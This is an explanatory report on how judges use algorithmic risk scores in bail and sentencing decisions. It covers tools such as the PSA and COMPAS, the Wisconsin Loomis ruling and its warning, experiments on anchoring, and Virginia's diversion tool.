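# Judges and algorithmic risk scores: how far courts rely on them and who answers for the decision

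## What a risk score is and how it reaches the judge

A risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to commit another offence or miss a court date. A formula calculates it from recorded facts such as age and criminal history. Courts in the United States and several other countries give these scores to judges, sometimes with a recommendation. Supporters hope the scores make decisions more consistent and reduce the number of people in jail. Critics fear that judges rely on them too heavily and can blame the software when a decision turns out badly.

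Courts and parole boards use risk scores at several points in a criminal case. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Americans call this the bail decision, and it often requires the person to post money to leave jail. After a conviction, a score may inform the sentence, and a parole board may later consult one before granting early release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US research group, that found dozens of these tools in American criminal justice and at least one in every state. In Spain, a police score also informs judges' decisions on protection orders for women who report a violent partner. Courts decide guilt on evidence about a past act, not on these scores, which estimate what a person may do next.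 At the bail stage, the law still presumes the person innocent.

### From facts to points

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and prediction tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most of the tools in use rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one real-world system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Many of the others are checklists that a clerk could fill in by hand.

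| Fact on record | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | None | 0 |
| | One or two | 1 |
| | Three or more | 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | None | 0 |
| | One | 2 |
| | Two or more | 3 |
| Age at arrest | 23 or older | 0 |
| | 22 or younger | 2 |

The points add up to a total between 0 and 7. The county that uses the checklist calls 0 to 2 "low" risk, 3 or 4 "moderate" and 5 to 7 "high". It recommends release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk and makes no recommendation for those at high risk. A 21-year-old man with one earlier conviction and one missed court date gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points, which is "high". A 23-year-old man with the same record gets 3 points, which is "moderate", so the county recommends releasing him without money bail.

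The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, works in much the same way but has more questions. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide. The PSA uses nine factors to predict separately whether a person will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence. The point tables are public. In the initiative's leaflet *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a charge pending at the time of arrest adds three points to the total for a new arrest, being 22 or younger adds two, and an earlier felony conviction adds one. Two or more missed court dates in the past two years add four of the seven possible points for failure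 to appear. The totals for failure to appear and new arrest are converted to scores from 1 to 6, and the total for a new violent arrest becomes a yes-or-no "violence flag". The weights come from regression, a method that measures how strongly each factor was associated with the outcome in past cases.

COMPAS, which the company Equivant (formerly Northpointe) sells, is harder to describe because the company documents little of how it works. Outsiders evidently cannot settle even what kind of model it is. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to a weighted sum.

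### Where the statistics stop

Each total on a checklist corresponds to a failure rate among people released in the past. Suppose the invented county reviews 1,000 people its judges released and counts as a failure anyone who missed court or was arrested again.

| Total points | People released | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 3–4 | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| 5 | 100 | 35 | 35% |
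| 6–7 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The man with 5 points belongs to a group in which 35 of 100 people failed. That rate describes the group and can't show whether he will fail, but the county can check it against new cases.

In the table, 35% counts as "high" only because the county drew the line at 5. That line labels 150 people "high", 90 of whom would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. If the county moves the line to 6, only 50 people carry the label, and 25 of those would have caused no problem. The move spares 65 people a label they did not deserve, but 35 people who go on to fail now count as "moderate" and come with a recommendation of release. Which line is better depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail a person who would have come back, compared with a missed hearing or a new crime, and that judgment cannot be derived from data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice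 of threshold as a normative matter, and they ask whether violent crimes should have a lower one.

Like the choice of cut-off, the decision to predict at all and the choices of outcome and accuracy measure are "normative exercises", according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). A county that counts any new arrest as a failure will rank people differently from one that counts only violent arrests.

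From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky used its own checklist, which ran from 0 to 24 points and rated scores of 14 or more as "high". A law of June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching what judges were already doing would have been 4. Moving the cut-off doesn't change the predictions, so the choice of 14 reflected a wish that judges release more people.

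With the PSA, each locality handles this step because the tool itself makes no recommendations. The initiative's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks a local team, which usually includes judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, to build a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. The grid does not include detention, because judges consult the grid only after deciding to release someone. *PSA Requirements* (2022), from the same initiative, also excludes money conditions. The team may add guidance that overrides the scores. For example, a person with no criminal record who is accused of serious violence can score very low, so many localities tell judges to consider closer supervision.

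The team also has to start without knowing the local success rate for each score. In the places where the designers developed and tested the PSA, people with the lowest scores had a success rate of about 90%. A new county learns its own rates only after using the PSA and analysing the results.

The statistical and policy parts of a risk score are hard to tell apart by the time it reaches the judge. The *PSA Scoring App*, a program for courts, computes the scores, applies the local grid and prepares the report. WTOP's *'No room for human error'* (2024) quoted a press release that described the new PSA in Prince William County, Virginia, as entirely automated. Automation prevents addition errors, but people still chose the weights, the cut-offs and the grid. They also choose the wording. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research wants reports to give a likelihood of success, while another office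 might give the same figure as a risk of failure. In Kentucky, a court officer described the case to the judge by telephone and could give the risk level, without the points behind it. The judge decided within a few minutes.

### How well the scores predict

How much weight a score deserves depends partly on its accuracy. Researchers mostly report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who later failed above a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks three in ten such pairs in the wrong order, so its scores are useful for assessing a large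 group of defendants but give rather little information about any one of them.

A simpler measure, the share of correct predictions, can mislead when reoffending is rare. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95% of the time. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A judge who reads "35%" also needs to know whether about 35 in 100 such people reoffend, which is called calibration, and few studies report it. Most studies also measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Whether the tools are fair to Black defendants remains in dispute, partly because when groups differ in recorded reoffending, a tool can almost never give scores the same meaning for each group and also make errors at the same rates.

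### Four arrangements

A score's effect on a decision depends on the authority it carries. Albright sets out four arrangements, from least to most reliant on the algorithm. In the first, the judge has no score. In the second, the judge sees only a score or level, such as "moderate". The third adds a recommendation, such as release without money bail, which the judge can reject. In the fourth, a binding rule determines the outcome from the score, and nobody exercises discretion.

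Courts that use scores generally work in the second or third arrangement, but some of the best-known evidence for algorithms compares the first with the fourth. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Albright discusses, simulated handing bail decisions over to a predictive algorithm and found that jail populations could fall by 42% with no rise in crime. The simulation assumes that the algorithm's predictions are followed, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge receives the advice and then decides for herself.

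The difference between the second and third arrangements is easy to overlook because the prediction can be the same in both. In the third, someone with authority also recommends how to respond to it. A judge who already knew the risk level learns nothing new about the defendant, but she learns what the legislature or the county would like her to do, and she can cite that afterwards.

### Agreement and influence

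It is easy to count how often judges' decisions match a recommendation, but this agreement doesn't measure influence. Influence is how much the score or recommendation changed the decisions. Suppose the invented county's checklist recommends release for 80 defendants and the judge releases 72 of them, so agreement is 90%. If she would have released 70 of those 72 without the checklist, it changed only two decisions. A stricter colleague who releases only 30 of the 80 seems to ignore the advice, but if he would have released 10 of those 30 on his own, the recommendation changed 20 decisions. Measuring influence requires a comparison with decisions made without the score.

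Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. They write the judge's own prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for things the record lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The tool's effect is the difference between D<sub>H</sub>, the human's decision alone, and D<sub>H+M</sub>, the human's decision with the machine's advice. Nobody can observe both for the same case, so researchers give judges the score in a random selection of cases, compare decisions before and after its introduction, or compare defendants just above and just below a cut-off. Random selection best separates the tool's effect from other influences. A law that introduces recommendations may also change policing in the same month, as Kentucky's did, and a simple before-and-after comparison then mixes the two effects.

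An override is a decision a judge makes against the tool's recommendation. An override based on U may correct the tool, while one based on ε adds error. At sentencing, a judge may accept the prediction entirely and still depart from the recommendation, because a sentence also serves retribution and deterrence.

Deference is narrower than influence, and means that the judge lets the score or recommendation settle a decision she would otherwise have made differently. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence supports. Influence alone does not prove automation bias, since a judge who changes her mind because the score ranks risk better than her hunch has made no mistake. A researcher would have to show that she relied on the score where it was weak or favoured it over better information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the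 field studies they reviewed.

### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the county raises its cutoff to 6, the man with 5 points goes home because of his new "moderate" label, and a month later he robs a shop. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean at least four different things.

They may be asking what caused the outcome. The man did, first of all, and the judge's order contributed. If the label changed the judge's mind, the officials who moved the cutoff contributed too. Software can be a cause in this sense without anybody being at fault.

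Defendants may want reasons for a decision. Accountability here means the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and attach consequences, though usage varies a good deal (Lechterman, 2021, *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*). *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who can ask a financial adviser for reasons and, if they are poor, complain to a supervisor or a regulator. A defendant's claim to reasons is surely stronger than a borrower's. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Surden, 2019) counts justification, explanation and the ability to appeal among the core values of a legal system. A point table can show how a defendant's score came to 5, but the judge still has to explain why that score warrants a night in jail.

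Whether newspapers and voters blame a judge may not depend on how good the judge's reasons were. Such blame is separate from legal liability, which American judges seldom face because they have broad immunity from damages for their rulings. Outside the courts, Colorado Lawyer's *AI Assisted Decision Making and Emerging Tort Liability* describes disputes over Colossus, a program that the insurer Allstate used in handling claims. In those disputes, responsibility stayed with the organisation that selected, configured and relied on the software. This is at best an analogy for a county that buys a risk tool.

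Once these senses are separated, the worry about scores divides into three possible shifts of responsibility. The first is from the judge to the tool. Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score. If the defendant then commits a crime, the judge faces criticism with a precise-looking number on the record against her, so it is safer for her to adopt the score and cite it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, use the term "agency laundering" for a related wrong, in which people obscure their own responsibility by letting a technology act for them. People may place some of the blame on a tool, but it cannot owe anyone reasons or pay damages. If the judge stops answering for the decision and nobody else starts, the defendant loses the ability to hold someone accountable for it.

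Responsibility may also shift from the judge to the policymaker who set the cut-off. Albright argues that when a recommended release ends badly, part of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation, which in Kentucky was the legislature. This gives the judge what she calls "reputational cover". She cites a report that New York City judges, after bail reform, routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. This shift is not obviously bad, because legislators should answer for the cut-offs they choose, and voters can remove them. But a legislature answers for a general rule, and someone still owes each defendant reasons for applying it to him.

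Some risk scores come from private vendors rather than public bodies. COMPAS is the usual example, and Wisconsin's highest court has allowed it at sentencing on condition that judges receive a written warning about its limits. When a company keeps its formula secret, neither judge nor defendant can trace how the score was calculated. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) replies that most risk tools in criminal justice are transparent, and that a public formula allows far more accountability than an individual judge, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. This seems right about the formula, since a defence lawyer who has the PSA tables and her client's record can recalculate the score and contest a wrong entry. But she can't learn from the tables why the judge followed the score in her client's case and set it aside in the next.

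## Wisconsin: the court that allowed COMPAS at sentencing and required a warning

In February 2013 Paul Zilly came before Judge James Babler in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to the deal. But Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which were high for future violent crime and medium for general reoffending. He said the risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported the case in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica.

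A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and that he disliked the idea of a decision resting on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler cut Zilly's prison term to 18 months. He said he would probably have given that term in the first place if he had not had COMPAS.

Judges rarely quantify a score's influence, but by Babler's account COMPAS added six months to Zilly's sentence. The score was not the only reason the plea deal failed, since he would have gone beyond a year in jail anyway. The figure may be off, because he was reconstructing his thinking nine months later, just after hearing COMPAS's creator express doubts about the tool. If the figure is roughly right, Babler deferred to the score for part of the sentence, which he would otherwise have set lower.

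### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In the same year, a La Crosse County judge used COMPAS in a case that went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court's decision, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), is the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing.

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets a judge weigh them when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the offences the defendant has admitted. For Loomis the maximum was 17 and a half years.

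The judge ordered a presentence report, which gives a court background on the offender. An attached COMPAS chart had three bars showing Loomis's scores, from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. He scored high on all three. The report also included an instruction from the state's Department of Corrections that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in setting the sentence.

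Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk assessment, which suggested to him that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He also counted the shooting charges against him. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years of confinement, followed by five years of supervision.

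Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that it carried a "tremendous risk" of overstating the danger an individual posed. He said a judge who looks at the chart does not know whether the tool is comparing the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne denied the request. He said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it.

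### Three due process arguments

Loomis appealed on due process grounds, citing the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He objected that the formula was secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

Wisconsin judges must base a sentence on accurate information, and defendants have a right to check it. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court found a breach of due process where a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report the defence never saw. Loomis argued that Northpointe's trade secret put him in much the same position. The Wisconsin justices found the analogy "imperfect" because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions with the answers, including that the police had arrested him 12 times. Loomis could correct a wrong answer or use other evidence to argue that the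 score itself was wrong.

This answer covers the formula's inputs but not the formula itself. Suppose the police had in fact arrested Loomis eight times. He could prove the mistake, but unless someone ran the program again, neither he nor the judge could tell whether the correction lowered his score. He also could not argue that COMPAS gives old arrests too much weight, because he did not know how much weight it gives them.

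The justices also knew little about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides about it and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but her colleagues refused it without giving a reason. She called the refusal a mistake.

The court considered conflicting studies of COMPAS's accuracy. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general scale reached the conventional benchmark of 0.70 but the violence scale fell short. New York had judged the tool's accuracy satisfactory in 2012, and Wisconsin had not finished its own study. The court said it was in no position to assess the science. It also did not need to consider whether COMPAS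 would pass the test for expert evidence at a trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

Loomis based his argument about individual treatment on the fact that risk assessment predicts how groups behave, which Northpointe's own guide for practitioners acknowledges. The Department of Corrections gives the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence resting mainly on such a score would raise a due process problem. But it held that a score used alongside other evidence gives the judge more information for fitting the sentence to the person. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the justices expected judges likewise to set aside a score that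 did not fit.

That reasoning depends on the judge having other information to check the score against. Judge Horne could consider the defendant's long criminal record and a disputed shooting. In a case with less information, a high score would influence the sentence more, and the judge would have less to check it against.

The formula's secrecy also contributed to the dispute over sex. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with men and women with women. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer, even though drinking statistics gave the law some support. That case concerned the separate guarantee of equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked, so whether such a claim would have succeeded remained open. On due process,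 the Wisconsin court held that ignoring sex would misclassify both men and women, because men reoffend more often, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex.

### Considering a score and relying on it

The court upheld the sentence and set rules for later cases. A judge may treat a COMPAS score as one relevant factor when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for that supervision. The score may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether supervision would be safe. A judge may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court thought a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a term because a sentence also punishes and deters. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

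The permitted uses of a score overlap with the forbidden ones. When a judge concludes, partly from a score, that a defendant cannot be supervised safely, prison is usually the remaining option. Horne cited COMPAS in this way when he ruled out probation. Diversion raises the same problem, because if low scores can keep some people out of prison, others will be imprisoned because their scores were not low.

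Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but feared that readers would misunderstand the main opinion because it used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. Using dictionary definitions, she distinguished considering a score, which means observing it and weighing it with other things, from relying on it, which means depending on it. She thought a court could consider a COMPAS score, but that a sentence that depended on one would violate due process.

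In practice, considering a score and relying on it are hard to keep apart. A judge might be undecided between probation and prison after reading everything else in the file, and then choose prison because of a high score. She has weighed the score with the other evidence, as Roggensack allows, but the sentence still depended on it. If judges had to avoid every such case, they could consider scores only when the scores made no difference. The majority's requirement of independent support avoids this problem, because it is met if the other reasons could justify the sentence without the score. But it also allows sentences that the judge would not have imposed without the score.

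### What an appeal court can detect

Suppose two judges, Adams and Baker, each sentence a man like Loomis to six years. Without the score, Adams would still have chosen six years, but Baker would have chosen four. Both mention the score in passing and then cite the seriousness of the crime, the man's long record and his earlier failures under supervision. With a maximum of 17 and a half years, those reasons would support a sentence of four, six or ten years. Only Baker let the score determine the severity of the sentence, but a reader could not tell that from the transcripts.

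The rules of review make a breach even harder to prove. Appeal courts in Wisconsin start from a strong presumption that a sentence is reasonable, and a defendant who says that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The best evidence is usually the judge's own account of what sentence he would have given without the score. Babler said that COMPAS had added six months to Zilly's sentence, while Horne said that it had added nothing to Loomis's. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted Horne's account and found that he had given the score "little or no weight", although he had mentioned it twice when explaining the sentence. Horne may well have been right, but a judge can be sincere about this and still mistaken, because he, like everyone else, cannot observe what he would have done without seeing the score.

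The duty to give other reasons exposes a judge who has none, and it gives the defendant something to dispute. But it also gives a judge who wants to avoid an appeal a reason to read the score and not mention it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS.

Abrahamson would have gone further, requiring any judge who considers a risk tool to discuss its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. An appeal court could then see whether the judge understood the tool, but not how much the tool had changed the sentence. To show that, judges would have to write down a provisional sentence before looking at the score, which the ruling does not require.

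### The written warning

What the court did require was a written notice in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment. The notice must list the limits on the score's use, and it should also give judges five cautions:

- The makers of COMPAS treat it as a trade secret and do not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
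- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for the Department of Corrections, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

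The justices wanted the department to revise the list of cautions as evidence came in, for example once Wisconsin had validated the tool. Horne had seen only the department's own instruction, not these cautions, when he sentenced Loomis, but the court did not treat this as a flaw in the sentence.

The cautions do not indicate how large the problems are. On race, for instance, Angwin and colleagues had published figures two months earlier for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had been labeled higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had been labeled lower risk, against 28.0% of Black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A Wisconsin judge reads only that some studies "have raised questions", which gives her no basis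 for deciding whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, a 5 or still an 8.

### Courts outside Wisconsin

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and in June 2017 it declined. It did so without deciding whether the Wisconsin ruling was correct, so the ruling stayed in force in Wisconsin, and other states remained free to decide for themselves.

Indiana's supreme court had already limited the use of risk scores in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). It encouraged judges to use risk assessments but barred them from treating a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, or from using it to set the total length of a sentence. They could use it to decide how the offender would serve the sentence, for instance under what kind of supervision. The Wisconsin justices quoted the Indiana decision in support of their own limits. Indiana's rule is perhaps a little easier to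 apply, because the length of a term and the manner of serving it are separate parts of a sentence, although a choice between prison and probation can still count as either.

Some state legislatures had limited judges' choice about whether to consider risk scores. By 2016, according to the Wisconsin opinion, Kentucky's statutes required sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment, and Washington's required courts to consider risk reports where available. Idaho included reoffending rates for low, moderate and high risk levels in many presentence reports. A judge who must consider a score cannot avoid its influence by declining to look at it, so more depends on whether she can discount it properly.

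### Does a warning change decisions?

Critics doubted from the start that the required warning would help. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quoted the law professor Danielle Citron, who called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted" because people tend to follow automated decisions even when they suspect a fault. Katherine Freeman, in a law journal, objected that the court had offered only "warning labels" against excessive reliance on COMPAS.

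Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warning in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. In their study, 878 American laypeople with jury experience worked on fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warning changed the participants' estimates of the likelihood of reoffending and how confident they were, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. They also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

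The researchers then tried to make the warning work by rewriting it in plain language and adding that machine predictions have low accuracy, but the results stayed essentially the same. In the main design, participants decided first without the prediction and then again with it, which might have tied them to their first answer. When the researchers dropped the first step, the warning still had no effect on bail decisions. Using more cases of violent crime did not change the results either.

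Only a different kind of pressure had an effect. Giving participants feedback on their answers and money for correct ones made a small, statistically weak difference. Adding strong graphical warnings made the effect clearer. People became less likely to follow the advice, but they turned away from it more when it was closer to the truth. The Wisconsin justices had hoped that their cautions would help judges decide how much weight a score deserved in a given case. To do that, judges have to tell good advice from bad, and the strongest warning in the experiment seems to have made participants worse at it.

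The warning may have changed participants' estimates but not their decisions because bail is a yes-or-no decision. A participant who refuses bail whenever she puts the risk above 50% will still refuse if a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 60%. A sentencing judge chooses a number of months, so the same change might shorten a prison term. The Wisconsin court wrote its warning for sentencing, so the lack of an effect on bail decisions does not quite prove that the warning is useless there, but it does make it hard to treat the warning as a dependable safeguard.

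A warning's effect also depends on whether the advice was influencing people at all. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave laypeople real bail cases with and without a machine prediction, and the prediction had only a small effect on their answers.

Another online experiment at first seems to support that finding. Researchers paid 225 people in the United States, split into three groups of 75, to predict whether 40 real defendants from Broward County would reoffend. The first group saw short profiles, the second also saw COMPAS scores, and the third saw both plus the Wisconsin caution about minority offenders. The groups were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, and the differences were small enough to be chance. COMPAS alone was right in 65.0% of cases. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody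 mentioned the caution.

The scores may still have influenced people without changing overall accuracy, by improving some answers and worsening about as many. To test for influence, the same researchers ran a second experiment in which they showed some participants each defendant's COMPAS score minus three points and others the score plus three, within a range of 0 to 10. The participants' own risk scores for the same 40 people averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised ones. The difference between these averages was a little over half the average difference between the scores shown to the two groups.

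Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. It matters in Loomis's case because an anchored judge may think she has formed her own view and the score happens to confirm it, which is close to how Horne described his use of COMPAS.

Another experiment with laypeople, from 2019, found that those who saw a risk tool's predictions still predicted less accurately than the tool did, evidently because they departed from its advice in the wrong cases. Taken with the results from the altered scores, this suggests that laypeople shift their predictions towards a score without being able to tell when to follow it. A general warning does not give them that ability.

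None of these participants was a judge. They read a few lines about each defendant, heard no lawyers and sent nobody to jail. Experience might make judges more willing to trust their own judgment over a chart, while fear of blame for a bad release could make them more likely to follow it. But expertise does not reliably prevent anchoring. In a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number proposed five months on average, and those who rolled a high one proposed eight.

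These tests of the warning did not use real judges, though at least one experiment on risk scores has. They also measured the warning's effect within a single session, whereas a Wisconsin judge sees the same notice in report after report. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study of AI disclaimers outside the courts, does not settle whether people stop noticing a disclaimer after seeing it many times. Its 52 respondents were mostly young, highly educated and comfortable with technology, and the disclaimers had little effect even on them.

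## Virginia: risk scores in felony sentencing

Wisconsin's justices had only Judge Horne's own account of how much COMPAS had affected the sentence he imposed. Virginia offers better evidence because its courts send the paperwork for felony sentences to a state commission that keeps a database. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used these records to study how sentences changed when judges began to receive risk scores.

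### A tool for keeping people out of prison

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature set out to divert a quarter of prison-bound nonviolent offenders to other sentences. It asked a new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to design a tool to identify those least likely to reoffend. The commission first tried the tool in six judicial circuits. The National Center for State Courts evaluated this pilot in *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*, which reported that the tool identified good candidates for diversion and that its benefits to the state exceeded its costs. Courts across Virginia began using a revised version on 1 July 2002.

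Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, an early draft of their article, describes how that version worked. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and looked for facts associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The score counted the type of offence, any additional offences, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier incarceration as an adult. It also counted sex, age, employment and marital status, although the commission dropped the last two when it revised the tool about ten years later. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more earlier incarcerations.

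To meet the legislature's target, the commission set the cut-off so that the quarter of defendants with the lowest scores fell below it. "Low risk" in Virginia therefore referred to a defendant's rank rather than a particular chance of reoffending.

Virginia scores only defendants who are convicted of a drug offence, larceny or fraud, have no violent crime on their record, and are recommended for jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. After the conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets. The judge gets a cover sheet with the guideline range and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the score is below the cut-off. The exact score appears on a later page, without a figure for how often people with that score reoffend.

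The guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who sentences outside the range must justify it in writing. A ticked box widens the range to include diversion. For a defendant facing prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months, diversion can be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For a defendant facing jail, it means probation or another sentence without incarceration. A judge can therefore divert a low-risk defendant, or disregard the box and impose the ordinary prison term, without having to explain either choice. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint a judge, and since 2009 it has looked at how often she complies with the guidelines. Both choices count as compliance, so that review gives her no reason to follow the tool.

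### Two defendants with nearly the same score

A person one point below the cut-off gets the recommendation, while a person one point above it, with almost the same estimated risk, does not. If their sentences differ sharply, the recommendation is the likely reason. Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of the cut-off, among roughly 9,400 defendants scored in the first two years. The two groups were similar in age, race, sex, criminal record and guideline sentence, and the researchers found no sign that officials had adjusted scores to move someone across the cut-off.

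Defendants just above the cut-off received sentences about 23% longer than those just below, according to the *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac's article (2023). The estimated gap was 1.75 months, in a sample with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The working paper adds that defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. For around six in every hundred people near the cut-off, the box therefore seems to have determined whether they were locked up, which is deference in the strict sense.

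In the working paper's data, judges diverted 44% of the defendants recommended for diversion and jailed or imprisoned the other 56%. They also diverted 16% of the defendants who were not recommended for it.

Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that "judges" is partly shorthand here. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence have already agreed. The prosecutor can see the score during those talks, and a ticked box may lead to a milder offer that the judge then approves. The jump at the cut-off therefore measures the recommendation's influence on everyone who helped decide the sentence.

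### Sentences moved, but the totals did not

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tool met its goal of reducing incarceration, which a jump at the cut-off does not show. They compared defendants who qualified for a score with felony defendants who did not, over the two years before and the two years after July 2002. They counted only a change in the gap between the groups as the tool's effect, because an equal fall in both groups' sentences would probably have had another cause. This method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and the researchers found no diverging trends in the years before the change.

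In the appendix, which covers some 65,000 cases, the tool's estimated effect on the chance of incarceration is a rise of one percentage point, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.7. The estimated effect on sentence length is a rise of 4%, which could be due to chance. The tool clearly failed to meet the target of diverting one offender in four.

The tool did shift incarceration toward people with higher predicted risk. They had already tended to get longer sentences, and after 2002 that link became between a quarter and a third stronger. The working paper estimates that sentences rose by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of eligible defendants and fell by about 7% for the least risky fifth. Judges evidently took the lack of a tick into account as well as a tick. The commission had meant the tool only to spare people prison, but a defendant without a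 tick now looked like someone the state had considered for diversion and rejected.

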